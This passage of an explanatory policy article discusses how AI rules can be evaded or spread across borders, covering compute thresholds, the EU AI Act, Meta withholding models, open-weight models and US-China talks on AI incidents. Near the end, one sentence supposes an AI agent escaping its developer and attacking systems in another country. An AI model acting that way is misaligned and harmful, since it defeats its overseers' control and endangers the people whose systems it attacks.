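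Companies may find it easier to change a product than to relocate. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. An AI developer might similarly train a model just below a compute threshold. This would be harmless if the smaller model were less dangerous, but better algorithms could make up for the reduced compute.

A company cannot avoid a rule by moving its headquarters if the rule depends on where its customers are. The EU's AI Act covers providers that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based. A Chinese or American developer must comply or give up its European customers, and may find it simpler to follow one safety process everywhere than to keep two. A rule in a large market can therefore change how companies behave in countries that have no such rule.

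A company can still choose to stay out of a market rather than comply with its rules. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. Market access also gives a government little influence over a developer that publishes its weights for free and earns nothing in that country. The government could forbid domestic cloud companies to host the model, which would stop most businesses from using it, but not a criminal who had already downloaded a copy.

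### Talks with China

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so an agreement with Beijing could do more about the lag than any extension of American law. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. Washington called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", while China's statement called it an AI dialogue.

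Neither measure limits what a company may train or release. An incident channel could still help if an AI agent escaped from a developer in one country and attacked systems in the other, because officials could explain what had happened before anyone mistook it for a deliberate attack.

A common safety standard would be much harder to agree on, because each government would want evidence that the other was enforcing it, and neither would readily let foreign inspectors into its leading laboratories. The two governments might begin with duties that each would have its own reasons to enforce even if it doubted that the other did, such as protecting model weights from criminals and terrorists.
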